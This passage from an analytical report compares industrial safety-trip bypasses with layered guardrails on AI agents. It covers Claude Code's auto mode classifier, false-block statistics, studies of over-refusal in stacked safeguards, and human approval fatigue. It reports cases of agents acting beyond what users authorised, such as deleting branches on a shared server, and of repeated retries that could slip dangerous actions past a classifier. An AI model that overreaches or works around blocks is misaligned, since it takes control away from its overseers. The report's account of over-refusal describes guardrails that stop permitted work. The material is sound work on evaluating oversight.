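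One of their rules, which has no exceptions, is that two layers protecting against the same accident must not be bypassed at the same time. Suppose two independent layers each have a PFD of 0.1 and are each bypassed for a tenth of the year. If the bypasses never overlap, the pair fails on 2.8 per cent of demands. If they always coincide, it fails on 10.9 per cent, even though each layer is bypassed for the same total time.

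### From request to return to service

The table lists the steps of a controlled bypass. *A bypass by any name is risky* (Elliott) and the engineering website Instrumentation Tools quote the relevant clauses of IEC 61511. The advice in the last column comes from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), mostly from AIChE's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* (2018).

| Step | IEC 61511 requires | CCPS advises |
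|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | approval of every bypass, and a hazard analysis showing that the plant can safely keep running | a bypass permit, and caution if the plant is unstable |
| Key or password | protection against unauthorised use | locks, controlled keys and passwords |
| Time limit | a defined maximum | a timer that ends start-up bypasses automatically |
| Substitute protection | measures that keep operation safe during repair or testing | enough to close the gap in protection, with equipment checked beforehand |
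| Display | an indication of every bypass, with alarms and manual shutdown still working | constant contact between the control room and the people doing the work |
| Log | a record of every bypass | a record as a plant change, or a written procedure |
| Shift handover | information for operators on the procedures and the time limit | an entry in the unit logbook and a discussion at handover |
| Return to service | a written procedure for clearing the bypass | automatic return to full operation after start-up |

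Before anyone approves a bypass, they need to know what the device protects against. According to a CCPS guide, they should also consider how the plant will keep an uneventful bypass from creating a false sense of security. *Managing the Defeat of Safety Instrumented System Trips and Alarms*, a paper by the insurance broker Marsh, recommends that the approver's seniority rise with the added risk. Seniority helps less if the approver is in a hurry, and AIChE warns that time pressure encourages a "seems OK to proceed" attitude.

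Deshpande, in *Safety Instrumented Bypass Management*, describes the revised procedure at TOTAL's Port Arthur refinery in Texas. An operator who suspects a faulty instrument must confirm the fault from other signs before bypassing the trip. The procedure forbids any bypass while the plant is upset for unknown reasons. The operator at Illiopolis, who apparently mistook a correctly locked valve for a faulty one, would have met neither requirement.

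The same procedure is less strict about start-up, waiving the risk assessment form for bypasses that let a tripped function reset, because the trip is already active and operators are watching closely. Yet start-up bypasses contributed to the accident at Bayer, and demands on the safety function are more likely during start-up. The procedure still requires operators to remove the bypass as soon as the readings are stable.

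Keys and passwords control who can bypass a function, but they do not ensure that the person understands the danger, as the Sterigenics explosion showed. According to Elliott, operators can turn the wrong hardware key switch, and the switch does not record who turned it. If the bypass is made in software through the ordinary control system, a failure of that system leaves operators unable to see either the process or the list of active bypasses. Elliott works for Schneider Electric, which sells a certified alternative to both methods.

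Substitute protection has the largest effect on risk. If the substitute fails with probability S, the formula becomes:

effective PFD = b × S + (1 − b) × PFD

Often the only substitute for a bypassed function is a person. Marszal wants the instructions to state which measurement to watch, at what value to act and what to do, and he asks whether anyone could act within the process safety time. At best, the person fails on one demand in ten, which is the limit HSE sets for a response to an alarm. With that person as a substitute, a function with a PFD of 0.001 that is bypassed 1 per cent of the time would have an effective PFD of 0.002 instead of 0.011. The break-even for the second sensor would rise from 82 hours to about 830.

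The plant gets this benefit only if the substitute is a safeguard it doesn't already rely on. Deshpande gives the example of a petrol tank protected against overfilling by an alarm that an operator answers and by an automatic trip. While the trip is bypassed, the operator checks that the delivery is going to the right tank, that the tank has room for it, and that the level is rising at the expected rate. Checking the route can prevent an overfill from starting. Watching the level adds less, because the plant already relies on the same operator to answer the level alarm.

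A bypass should block only the trip, so that the measurement and its alarms still reach the operator. "Forcing" is riskier because an engineer fixes a value inside the safety controller. In Marszal's example, a level reading stays at 50 per cent whatever the liquid does. IEC 61511 rules out forcing as part of normal operating procedures. The standard permits forcing while the safety system stays in service only with written procedures, restricted access and an announcement or alarm.

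At Port Arthur, the board operator, shift supervisor and outside operator could each have a paper copy of the bypass form, and the copies could show different statuses. The refinery replaced them with an electronic form and requires each shift to tell the next about active bypasses, in writing and in person. A bypass may last up to 60 hours, or five shifts. After that it needs authorisation for "extended use", and then a long-term plan that provides equivalent protection. But a shift supervisor can grant both the original approval and the extension, so a longer bypass doesn't necessarily get a more senior review.

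The last step, removing the bypass, can itself cause a trip, because the function acts at once if the measurement is beyond its limit. Elliott describes software that blocks removal in that state. This prevents an accidental shutdown, but if the reading is true, it also keeps the protection off during a real demand. An operator needs to find out whether the reading is true before waiting for it to recover.

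### What inspectors found on five platforms

Several of the companies that BSEE inspected had rules for tagging and tracking bypasses, but their staff did not adequately record the bypasses on paper or electronically. At several facilities, the software that stores alarms and control actions was not working. Some procedures required audits of bypassing, but BSEE received no such audits for the platforms it visited.

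Operators also bypassed more than they needed to. A pressure transmitter may serve both a low-pressure and a high-pressure trip, and a start-up may require bypassing only the low one. Operators commonly chose a "maintenance bypass", which disables both trips and stays in force even if the transmitter fails or loses power. Some platforms had selectors that bypassed a whole group of devices at once. In most cases, there was no preset list of bypasses for common tasks, so keeping the number to a minimum depended solely on the control-room operator's competence.

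One company allowed bypasses of up to 12 hours once the control-room operator and the installation manager had discussed them. US rules permit bypasses only for start-up, maintenance or testing, but the companies disagreed on whether "maintenance" covers repair and troubleshooting.

On one platform, the entire safety system was in bypass during production, and nobody knew. A project team had changed the control logic for construction work during a shutdown and did not change it back before the restart. A time limit in a permit system would not have caught this, because the team had bypassed the safety system by editing the program. BSEE recommends that companies document such changes, reverse them before the project ends, and ensure that operators' screens can show every bypassed device.

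The inspection is one of the few published checks on compliance, but it covered five platforms that BSEE picked for a risk-based inspection, so its results may not be typical. The published results also don't include how many bypasses exceeded their limits, or by how much. Deshpande says the new procedure at Port Arthur improved the handling of bypasses across shifts, but gives no figures.

### Removing the reason for the bypass

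Controls shorten a bypass or make it safer, while engineering changes can make it unnecessary. AIChE lists elimination first among its measures. We can roughly compare these approaches using the earlier sensors, assuming that each false trip leads to 100 hours of bypass unless a rule shortens it.

| Arrangement | False trips per year | Effective PFD |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo2, 100 hours of bypass after each false trip | 0.10 | 0.0018 |
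| 1oo2, with a strict limit of 24 hours | 0.10 | 0.0009 |
| 2oo3, 100 hours of bypass after each false trip | 0.0026 | 0.0009 |

The time limit and the change in voting give the same protection, but the time limit works only if people obey it every time, and it does not reduce false trips. The third sensor costs money and needs maintenance, but its benefit depends much less on discipline.

With 2oo3 voting, a technician can also test or repair one sensor while the other two still protect the plant, which removes a common reason for bypassing the whole function. But if the plant runs well on two sensors, staff may put off repairing the third.

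More reliable sensors reduce false trips without changing the logic, but they can't prevent false demands, such as when waves set off a level switch in a sump. A different type of sensor might not respond to the waves, but it would have its own failure modes, and engineers would have to check that it still detects a real overfill.

Filters and delays keep short disturbances from causing trips, but the delay plus the response times of the sensor, logic and valve must fit within the process safety time. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) describes a study by the engineering company Fluor of a high-temperature trip for a steam system at a UK refinery. The trip was meant to protect against loss of the spray water that cools the steam. Simulation showed that a delayed trip with two set points would give the control system time to correct milder failures and avoid needless shutdowns, without compromising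 protection.

In a typical scheme of this kind, the lower limit starts a timer that trips the plant if the temperature has not recovered when it runs out, and the higher limit trips the plant at once. Suppose damage begins at 560 °C, the limits are 530 and 545 °C, the timer runs for 20 seconds, and the temperature keeps rising at the same rate for five seconds after a trip. If the temperature rises slowly, at half a degree per second, the controls have 20 seconds to correct it, and if they fail, it peaks at 542.5 °C. If it rises at two degrees per second, it peaks at 555 °C. An immediate trip at 530 °C would have limited that peak to 540 °C, so the scheme reduces the margin below damage from 20 °C to 5 °C. A rise faster than three degrees per second would cause damage, so the designer has to know the fastest credible rise.

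Separate start-up logic replaces the operator's bypass with an automatic one. AIChE recommends that this bypass begin only after the required permissives are met and end after a set time. The logic can suspend only the trip that obstructs the start, such as the low-pressure trip in BSEE's example, and leave the high-pressure trip active. The time limit is hard to choose. AIChE suggests asking in hazard reviews whether it is long enough to start the process but too short for an accident to develop. If operators find the limit too short, they may use another bypass, as they did at Rotterdam. An error in the logic could also leave the plant in start-up mode, with the trip suspended, during normal running.

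Some interlock conditions never need to be bypassed. The purge timer on a gas-fired heater makes operators wait while air clears gas from the firebox, and AIChE reports that bypassing it has caused many explosions and deaths. A stronger fan might shorten the wait, but only if engineers confirmed that the shorter purge still cleared the gas.

A plant can also respond in stages. When the flow through a heater begins to fall, the controls could first cut the burners to a low flame and trip the heater only if the flow kept falling. A false reading would then reduce output instead of causing a full shutdown and restart, so operators would have less reason to bypass the function. However, the first stage takes up time that the trip may need, and a low flame goes out more easily, which could cause the trip the designer wanted to avoid. If both stages use the same fuel valve, both fail if it sticks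 open.

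## How false blocks accumulate in layered AI agent guardrails

An AI agent carries out a task through tool calls, which are requests to run a command, edit a file or use another program. Developers add guardrails, which are checks outside the model's own reasoning that can block, change or escalate these requests. If an action runs only when every guardrail allows it, the guardrails are the gates of a conjunctive interlock that is applied again at each step. A false block, the counterpart of a spurious trip, occurs when a gate stops a harmless action. A gate's false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through.

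### The gates an action may meet

| Gate | What it examines | Can it stop an action alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | the user's request | yes, because the model never proposes the action |
| Input filter | text from the user, web pages or files | some can, others only add a warning |
| Permission rule | the tool or command, compared with a list | a deny rule can, while an ask rule calls for a person |
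| Action classifier | the proposed action and its context | yes |
| Sandbox limit | the files and networks a running action tries to reach | yes, though the action may already have started |
| Human approval | a prompt describing the next action | yes |

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has gates of all six kinds. Prompt instructions affect what its model tries to do, but the surrounding program enforces the permission rules, according to Anthropic's documentation. Deny rules apply in every mode, even the one that skips almost all approval prompts. They also apply before the action classifier runs, so the classifier cannot allow a harmless action that a badly written deny rule has blocked.

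Other checks work more like alarms than trips. Claude Code scans web pages, files and command output for planted instructions, but it only adds a warning to what the model reads when it finds something suspicious. Similarly, the classifier can refuse to let the agent hand part of a task to a second agent, but it can only attach a warning to the results the second agent returns.

### Two stages that must agree

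In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier handles most of the approval prompts a person would otherwise see. Since August it has been the default for new sessions on the company's individual and team plans.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of action. File reads, searches and other actions that change nothing run without a check. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can review and reverse them. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the project.

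The classifier has two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to err towards blocking. The second examines only the actions the first has flagged, and reasons step by step before deciding. The classifier blocks an action only if both stages flag it, which is 2oo2 voting.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
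|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorised. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches of a code project, and it tried to delete branches on the shared server.

The second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 21 but increased the number of missed overeager actions by a factor of 2.6. This is the same kind of tradeoff as 2oo2 voting in the earlier sensor example.

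Adding the second stage looks favourable when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose ten in 10,000 actions are dangerous. The first stage alone would stop about nine of them, along with 849 harmless actions. The two stages together would stop about eight, along with 40 harmless actions. The second stage removes about 800 false blocks for each extra dangerous action it lets through, and the share of blocks that are correct rises from 1 to 17 per cent. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the extra dangerous action could do.

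The 17 per cent rate for missed actions is uncertain because it rests on only 52 cases. About nine were missed, which is compatible with a true rate from 9 to 30 per cent. The two stages are far from independent, since they receive the same input and differ only in their final instruction. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

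### From one action to a whole session

A rate of 0.4 per cent means one false block in 250 harmless actions, and a long task can exceed that number. The formula for repeated decisions, 1 − (1 − f)^n, gives the chance that a session meets at least one:

| Actions in the session | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 4% |
| 50 | 99% | 18% |
| 200 | almost 100% | 55% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 98% |

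About 55 per cent of 200-action sessions would therefore have at least one false block even with the second stage. The 0.4 per cent false-block rate is based on roughly 40 false blocks, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 44 to 66 per cent of sessions.

A larger uncertainty is which actions to count. The 10,000 calls came from Anthropic's employees, and the company says the test covered the full pipeline, but it does not say whether the sample includes calls that skip the classifier, such as file reads. If it does, the 55 per cent chance of a false block applies to a session of 200 calls of any kind. Otherwise, only calls that reach the classifier count, and a 200-call session in which half the calls skipped it would have a 33 per cent chance of a false block.

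The denominator can change a published false-block rate considerably. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which Ji and colleagues gave the agent deliberately ambiguous tasks. Auto mode blocked 22 harmless actions, which was 19.8 per cent of all harmless actions but 31.9 per cent of those that reached the classifier. Both rates are far above 0.4 per cent, presumably because the tasks left it unclear what the user had authorised.

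Evidence from everyday use suggests that false blocks affect fewer sessions than the calculation for 200 actions implies. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a denial, whether right or wrong. Even if all these denials were false, a false-block rate of 0.4 per cent per action would produce that figure in sessions of about 26 actions. For sessions averaging 200 actions, the rate would have to be about 0.05 per cent.

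False blocks may also cluster in a few sessions, leaving most with none. Anthropic doesn't report how long Gusto's sessions were or what share of denials were wrong, so these explanations remain unconfirmed. The August announcement also doesn't give a newer false positive rate for real traffic.

### What happens after a denial

Auto mode limits the time lost to each false block. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. The session continues, and according to Anthropic, the agent usually needs only one retry after a false positive.

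The March version stopped the agent and escalated to the user after three denials in a row or 20 in one session. If no user was present, it ended the process. According to Anthropic's August description, Claude Code falls back to manual approval at the same thresholds.

If false blocks were independent, a harmless session would rarely reach either limit. At a false-block rate of 0.4 per cent per action, three in a row would occur in about one 200-action session in 80,000. But a retry may fail for the same reason as the first attempt. If the classifier blocked half of all retries that followed a false block, about 18 per cent of 200-action sessions would have three in a row.

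Such repeats are likely when the agent needs something that the classifier doesn't treat as trusted. By default, only the code repository in which the user is working is trusted, so the classifier may block an agent each time it tries to save necessary files to the company's own storage. Anthropic lets organisations list their trusted repositories, storage and domains, which removes a common cause of false blocks without making the classifier more lenient about everything else.

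Without the second stage, the first would produce an average of 17 false blocks in 200 actions, and about a quarter of harmless sessions would reach the limit of 20. Users in those sessions would then be answering prompts again, which auto mode was built to avoid.

Retries also weaken protection, because an agent that keeps attempting a dangerous action gives the classifier several chances to miss it. If each of three versions of the action independently had a 17 per cent chance of passing, at least one would pass 43 per cent of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because a classifier that catches the first version will often catch the next.

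The August version includes "hard denies", which block categories of action such as sending code or secrets to an outside service, no matter how often the agent retries. A user who wants such an action must run the command personally or leave auto mode. A false block in one of these categories therefore gives the user a reason to switch the classifier off.

### Seven safeguards on one model

A stack's total false-block rate depends on how often its gates block the same harmless inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured this in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot model from 2023. The model answered questions and did not act as an agent, but any one safeguard could prevent an answer. They counted every unanswered harmless prompt as a false refusal, whether a filter blocked it or the model declined to answer.

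One test used 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. The other used 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a collection for testing excessive refusal.

| Arrangement | 100 matched prompts | 400 OR-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model with no safeguard | 8% | 16% |
| Filter for improbable text | 8% | 16% |
| Filter for unusual tokens | 8% | 16% |
| Probe of an early layer of the model | 15% | 17% |
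| Vote over altered copies of the prompt | 20% | 31% |
| Probe of a middle layer | 26% | 25% |
| Separate guard model | 26% | 35% |
| Added instruction that encourages refusal | 39% | 86% |
| **Refused with at least one safeguard, tested singly** | 60% | 90% |
| **The same, if refusals were independent** | 81% | 97% |
| **All seven assembled** | 83% | 99.5% |

The 60 per cent is the share of prompts that went unanswered in at least one of the seven separate tests. If the safeguards refused prompts independently of one another, the expected share would be 81 per cent, so Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that they reject many of the same harmless prompts.

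Much of that overlap comes from the model, though, which refuses 8 per cent of the matched prompts without any safeguard. Each of the seven rates includes those refusals. If the model always refuses the same 8 per cent and the safeguards' additional refusals are independent, the share of prompts refused under at least one safeguard would be 68 per cent. Counting the model's own refusals seven times therefore explains more than half of the gap between 81 and 60. The same correction for OR-Bench gives 92 per cent, close to the measured 90. These results suggest that the safeguards' own refusals overlap only modestly.

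The assembled stack refused more prompts than either calculation predicted. It refused all 60 matched prompts in the union and another 23 that had been answered in every separate test. Two of the safeguards change what the model generates, one by adding an instruction and the other by replacing the prompt with several altered copies and taking a vote. Together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. The formula 1 − (1 − f)^n cannot predict such refusals, because it holds only if adding a gate leaves the other gates' decisions unchanged.

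Interactions between safeguards also make it hard to judge one by how it performs alone. The guard model alone left 26 per cent of the matched prompts unanswered, but removing it from the stack lowered the unanswered share only from 83 to 82 per cent. A developer who wanted to reduce false refusals would have to test the stack with each safeguard removed in turn.

The thresholds did not carry over from one set of prompts to another. Alotaibi and Ahmed set both filters and both probes to block 1 per cent of 805 general instructions, but on the matched prompts the middle-layer probe raised refusals from 8 to 26 per cent.

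These totals are too high to apply to ordinary conversation because the prompts resemble harmful requests or come from a test of over-refusal. They also vary by model, and with Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily, the assembled stack answered none of the harmless prompts. The experiment is stronger evidence that the false-block rate must be measured on the whole stack than it is for any particular rate.

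### A stack calculated from estimates

Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, worked from the opposite direction and calculated a total from estimates for each layer. The design is for government chatbots and has seven layers. Patil took false positive rates from published research and experience with similar tools:

| Layer | Estimated false positive rate |
|---|---|
| Access control | about 0% |
| Pattern filter | 0.5% |
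| Classifier of the user's intent | 3.5% |
| Tracking of risk across the conversation | 1.0% |
| Detection of unusual behaviour | 2.5% |
| Agreement among several models | 0.5% |
| Human review | about 0% |

If any layer could block a query on its own and the layers' errors were independent, the stack would refuse 7.8 per cent of harmless queries. Patil considers this modelled rate unacceptable for a public service.

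The proposed remedy is to let the three layers with the highest false-block rates raise flags instead of blocking. The system then refuses a query only when enough risk has accumulated. If 30 per cent of flags lead to a block and the model comparison runs only on high-risk queries, the total false-block rate falls to about 2.6 per cent. The 30 per cent is an assumption, and at 50 per cent the total would be 4.0 per cent.

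Patil also simulated four of the layers, from the pattern filter to the detection of unusual behaviour. Based on the estimates above, these layers should together falsely flag about 7.3 per cent of harmless queries, but in the simulation they flagged 13.8 per cent. Most of the difference came from the intent classifier, which flagged 11.5 per cent of harmless queries instead of the estimated 3.5. That one poor estimate caused more error in the calculation than the assumption of independence was likely to cause.

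Requiring corroboration lowered the simulated rate of false blocks from 13.8 to 2.9 per cent. A flag from the intent classifier led to a block only if another layer detected a risk or the classifier flagged at least two turns of the conversation. This is a form of voting, with the same trade-off as 2oo2.

### From false alarms to unfinished tasks

Users care more about whether an agent finishes the job than about the number of false blocks. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both for agents that control a robot in a simulated home. An agent with GPT-4o as its planner and no guardrail completed 64.77 per cent of 300 safe household tasks.

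If a false alarm always ended the task, and false alarms were equally likely on easy and hard tasks, the completion rate would be 64.77 per cent multiplied by the share of tasks without a false alarm. The last column of the table gives this prediction.

| Guardrail | Safe tasks falsely stopped | Tasks completed | Predicted completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, fixed rules for each action | 3.36% | 63.76% | 62.6% |
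| Llama Guard, checking plans with an image | 11.71% | 57.86% | 57.2% |
| EMBGuard, checking plans with an image | 19.40% | 50.50% | 52.2% |
| Llama Guard, checking plans from text | 21.67% | 53.00% | 50.7% |
| EMBGuard, checking plans from text | 31.10% | 45.82% | 44.6% |
| RoboSafe, generated rules for each action | 91.00% | 11.33% | 5.8% |

The prediction is within about two percentage points for the first five guardrails, so false alarms explain nearly all of the lost completions. RoboSafe completed about twice as many tasks as predicted. It is the only one of the four systems in the table that can make the agent replan after an interception, which probably saved some tasks that a hard block would have ended. But replanning did not make up for stopping nine safe tasks in ten. It also takes time, and agents with RoboSafe took 4.45 times as long on average as agents without a guardrail.

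It is less clear how much guardrails reduce the work that programming agents finish. In *AgentGuard* (2026), Claude Code completed 49 per cent of harmless tasks without a guardrail and 42 per cent with one. The difference was not statistically significant, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a loss of 17 percentage points to a gain of 3, so a substantial loss remains possible.

Studies also differ in what they count as one false positive. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) counts a task as a false positive if the guardrail causes even one needless refusal. By this measure, a defence called MAGE had a false positive rate of 30 per cent on ten database tasks and 20 per cent on ten command-line tasks. If a task took 20 actions, a false positive rate of 1.8 per cent per action would produce the 30 per cent rate. Rates per task and per action therefore can't be compared unless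 the number of actions per task is known.

Two other defences in the study had no false positives in 50 tasks. With so few tasks, their true rates could still be as high as about 6 per cent.

### What a gate can see

Many false blocks occur because a gate judges an action by its wording. *TRACE* (2026), a study of safety checks on long agent tasks, found that most false positives came from confusing security-related language with a violation. Words such as "disarm" and "webshell" were enough to mislead the checks. If several gates read the same text, one such word could set off all of them. More gates of that kind would therefore add fewer false blocks than gates whose errors were independent, but they would also tend to miss the same violations.

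A gate can also misfire when it checks a different kind of input from the kind it was trained on. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions when its classifier checked every type of action. The classifier, which was trained to detect malicious instructions in ordinary text, caused 14 of those blocks by flagging file operations, emails and web requests as malicious with complete confidence.

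The default settings send those types of action past the classifier to a slower evaluator, and with them the system blocked none of the 50. This permanently bypasses an unreliable gate for those actions and replaces it with another gate. The absence of false blocks may be partly luck, because the evaluator had caused the other four. *Parallax* attributes those four to variation between runs, not to the stricter settings, so they could also occur under the default ones.

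More information can reduce false blocks without making the gate less strict. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 pairs of programming tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and command, but in one the command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file, and in the other it ran a harmless tool.

Five existing approvers blocked between 0 and 15.7 per cent of the safe tasks that were paired with dangerous ones. The approver that blocked no safe tasks also blocked no dangerous ones. Auto mode, tested with an OpenAI model as its classifier, blocked 3.9 per cent of the safe tasks. This rate is per task and comes from unusual tasks, so it does not contradict Anthropic's figure of 0.4 per cent per call.

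Wu and colleagues then gave their own approver different amounts of information:

| What the approver could see | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|
| The command alone | 52.0% |
| The whole dialogue | 61.8% |
| The whole dialogue and a prediction of the command's effects | 61.8% |
| The whole dialogue and the command's observed effects | 1.0% |

More dialogue made the approver more suspicious, and a prediction left it just as uncertain. Only the observed effects could distinguish a harmless tool from a harmful one. Making the threshold stricter or more lenient would not have helped, because an approver that sees the same text in both cases cannot tell them apart.

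To obtain this evidence, the system saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command in isolation and records which files and network connections it touches. The system keeps the changes if the approver approves the command; otherwise it restores the snapshot and returns the reason to the agent. Isolation adds about half a second to each allowed command.

The method works only for effects that stay inside the isolated workspace. Restoring a snapshot cannot recall an email or undo a change to a remote database, so Wu and colleagues disable the network during the trial run. For such actions, the approver sees what the command tried to send and where, but must still predict what would happen next.

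## How people respond to approval prompts from AI agents

When no rule or classifier determines whether an agent may act, an approval prompt leaves the decision to the user, so the protection it provides depends on how carefully the user reads it.

### Approving prompts and avoiding them

In August 2026 Anthropic published figures on how people use Claude Code, as part of its case for replacing most prompts with auto mode:

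| Behaviour | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Proposed plans that users rejected | 39% |
| Users who had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% |
| Active command-line users who had written their own allow-rule for shell commands | 49.5% |

Bypass mode skips almost all prompts. An allow-rule skips them only for commands that match a pattern, but many users had written very broad patterns. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43 per cent allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a script can delete files or send data. It is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule had exempted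 nearly everything from review, compared with about half if they are shares of users with a rule.

People bypass approval prompts for a reason familiar from machine guards, which is that they slow the work down. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a software practitioner complains that prompts defeat the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes engineers at the self-driving company Nuro who hated approving prompts. One of them built a tool that approved the routine 90 per cent automatically and sent the rest to a colleague.

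In Anthropic's March figures, users approved 93 per cent of prompts and refused 7 per cent. Refusals fell to 3 per cent within a few months. Users may have become less attentive, but the agent may also have proposed fewer bad actions.

Users rejected 39 per cent of plans, which shows that people do engage with some requests. It is weaker evidence of attention to safety, because the option to reject a plan reads "No, keep planning" and lets the user ask for changes. Someone may reject a harmless plan because they want a different design.

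### What a high approval rate can and can't show

An approval rate depends on how carefully the reviewer checks requests and on how many of them should be refused. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99 per cent of all requests.

Automatic reviewers, which don't get tired, also approve nearly everything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer for OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. The reviewer judges actions that would leave the sandbox, the restricted area in which the agent normally works, and approves about 99 per cent of them. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that a similar classifier at Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, approves about 96 per cent of the actions it reviews. The 97 per cent approval rate among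 Claude Code's users lies between the two.

The three systems send different actions for review, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. But they show that a 97 per cent approval rate doesn't by itself indicate careless clicking. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Measuring users' attention requires prompts with known right answers.

### One dangerous prompt per session

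Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to study how people respond to permission prompts. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's response. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

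The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers refused about 17 per cent of those that came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed about the same throughout.

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

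| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

### Requiring both to approve

If a command could run only when both the classifier and the person approved it, the two together would have stopped 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 per cent. The classifier alone stopped 89.0 per cent, so requiring the person's approval as well adds about half a percentage point. For someone who relies on prompts alone, adding the classifier raises the share of commands stopped from 13.6 to 89.6 per cent.

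This is partly because the two gates tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused 14.6 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2 per cent of those it allowed. If the errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of six, and the two gates together would have stopped 90.5 per cent. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. The commands that got past the classifier were probably also harder for people to recognise.

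The extra protection also takes a lot of time. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and a person reviews everything the classifier reviews. At the testers' rate, the person would answer about 175,000 prompts for each dangerous command that the classifier would have missed. At eight seconds a prompt, that is about 390 hours of work.

An attentive reviewer who caught 60 per cent of the classifier's misses would raise the combined catch rate to 95.6 per cent, and would have to review about 15,000 prompts for each extra catch. The half-point gain therefore applies to a second gate where people approve most prompts with little scrutiny, and a careful person reviewing only a few important actions could do better.

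### How far to trust the experiment

With 1,053 testers, sampling error is small, and the 13.6 per cent could be anything from about 12 to 16. The set-up raises larger doubts because Anthropic commissioned the study, sells the product that did better, and published the result in the announcement that made this product the default.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted files. Commands could do no real damage in the test environment, and testers might reasonably have assumed this. Developers protecting their own work might refuse more often. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, so the results could be biased in either direction.

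The fall from 17 to 5 per cent looks like fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. If the timing wasn't random, testers who approved everything quickly may have reached their fiftieth prompt more often than careful ones, in which case the later group would have been less attentive from the start.

The study also reports only one of the two error rates, leaving out the share of harmless prompts that the testers refused. A full comparison would need both, because a tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100 per cent.

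The comparison is with typical users rather than careful ones. In its March post, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action by hand. In August it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session separately for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 means damage such as deleting rows of live data from a business's production database.

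Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The gap held at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, so they depend on how readily the pipeline flags each kind. Suppose it flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions. Then 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto mode sessions would be seriously harmful, so auto mode would have more serious harm despite its lower percentage. The ranking reverses whenever the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates.

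Users also choose the mode to suit the task. Vorwerck describes a cloud engineer at Gusto who turns off auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions include more of the work that could cause production-level harm. The comparison between modes suggests that manual approval does not prevent serious harm, but it can't show how much harm auto mode avoids.

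### The commands that still get through

The day after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out on his blog that auto mode would still have allowed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He accepted that people stop reading repeated prompts and that auto mode is better than relying on them, but he wanted more independent confirmation.

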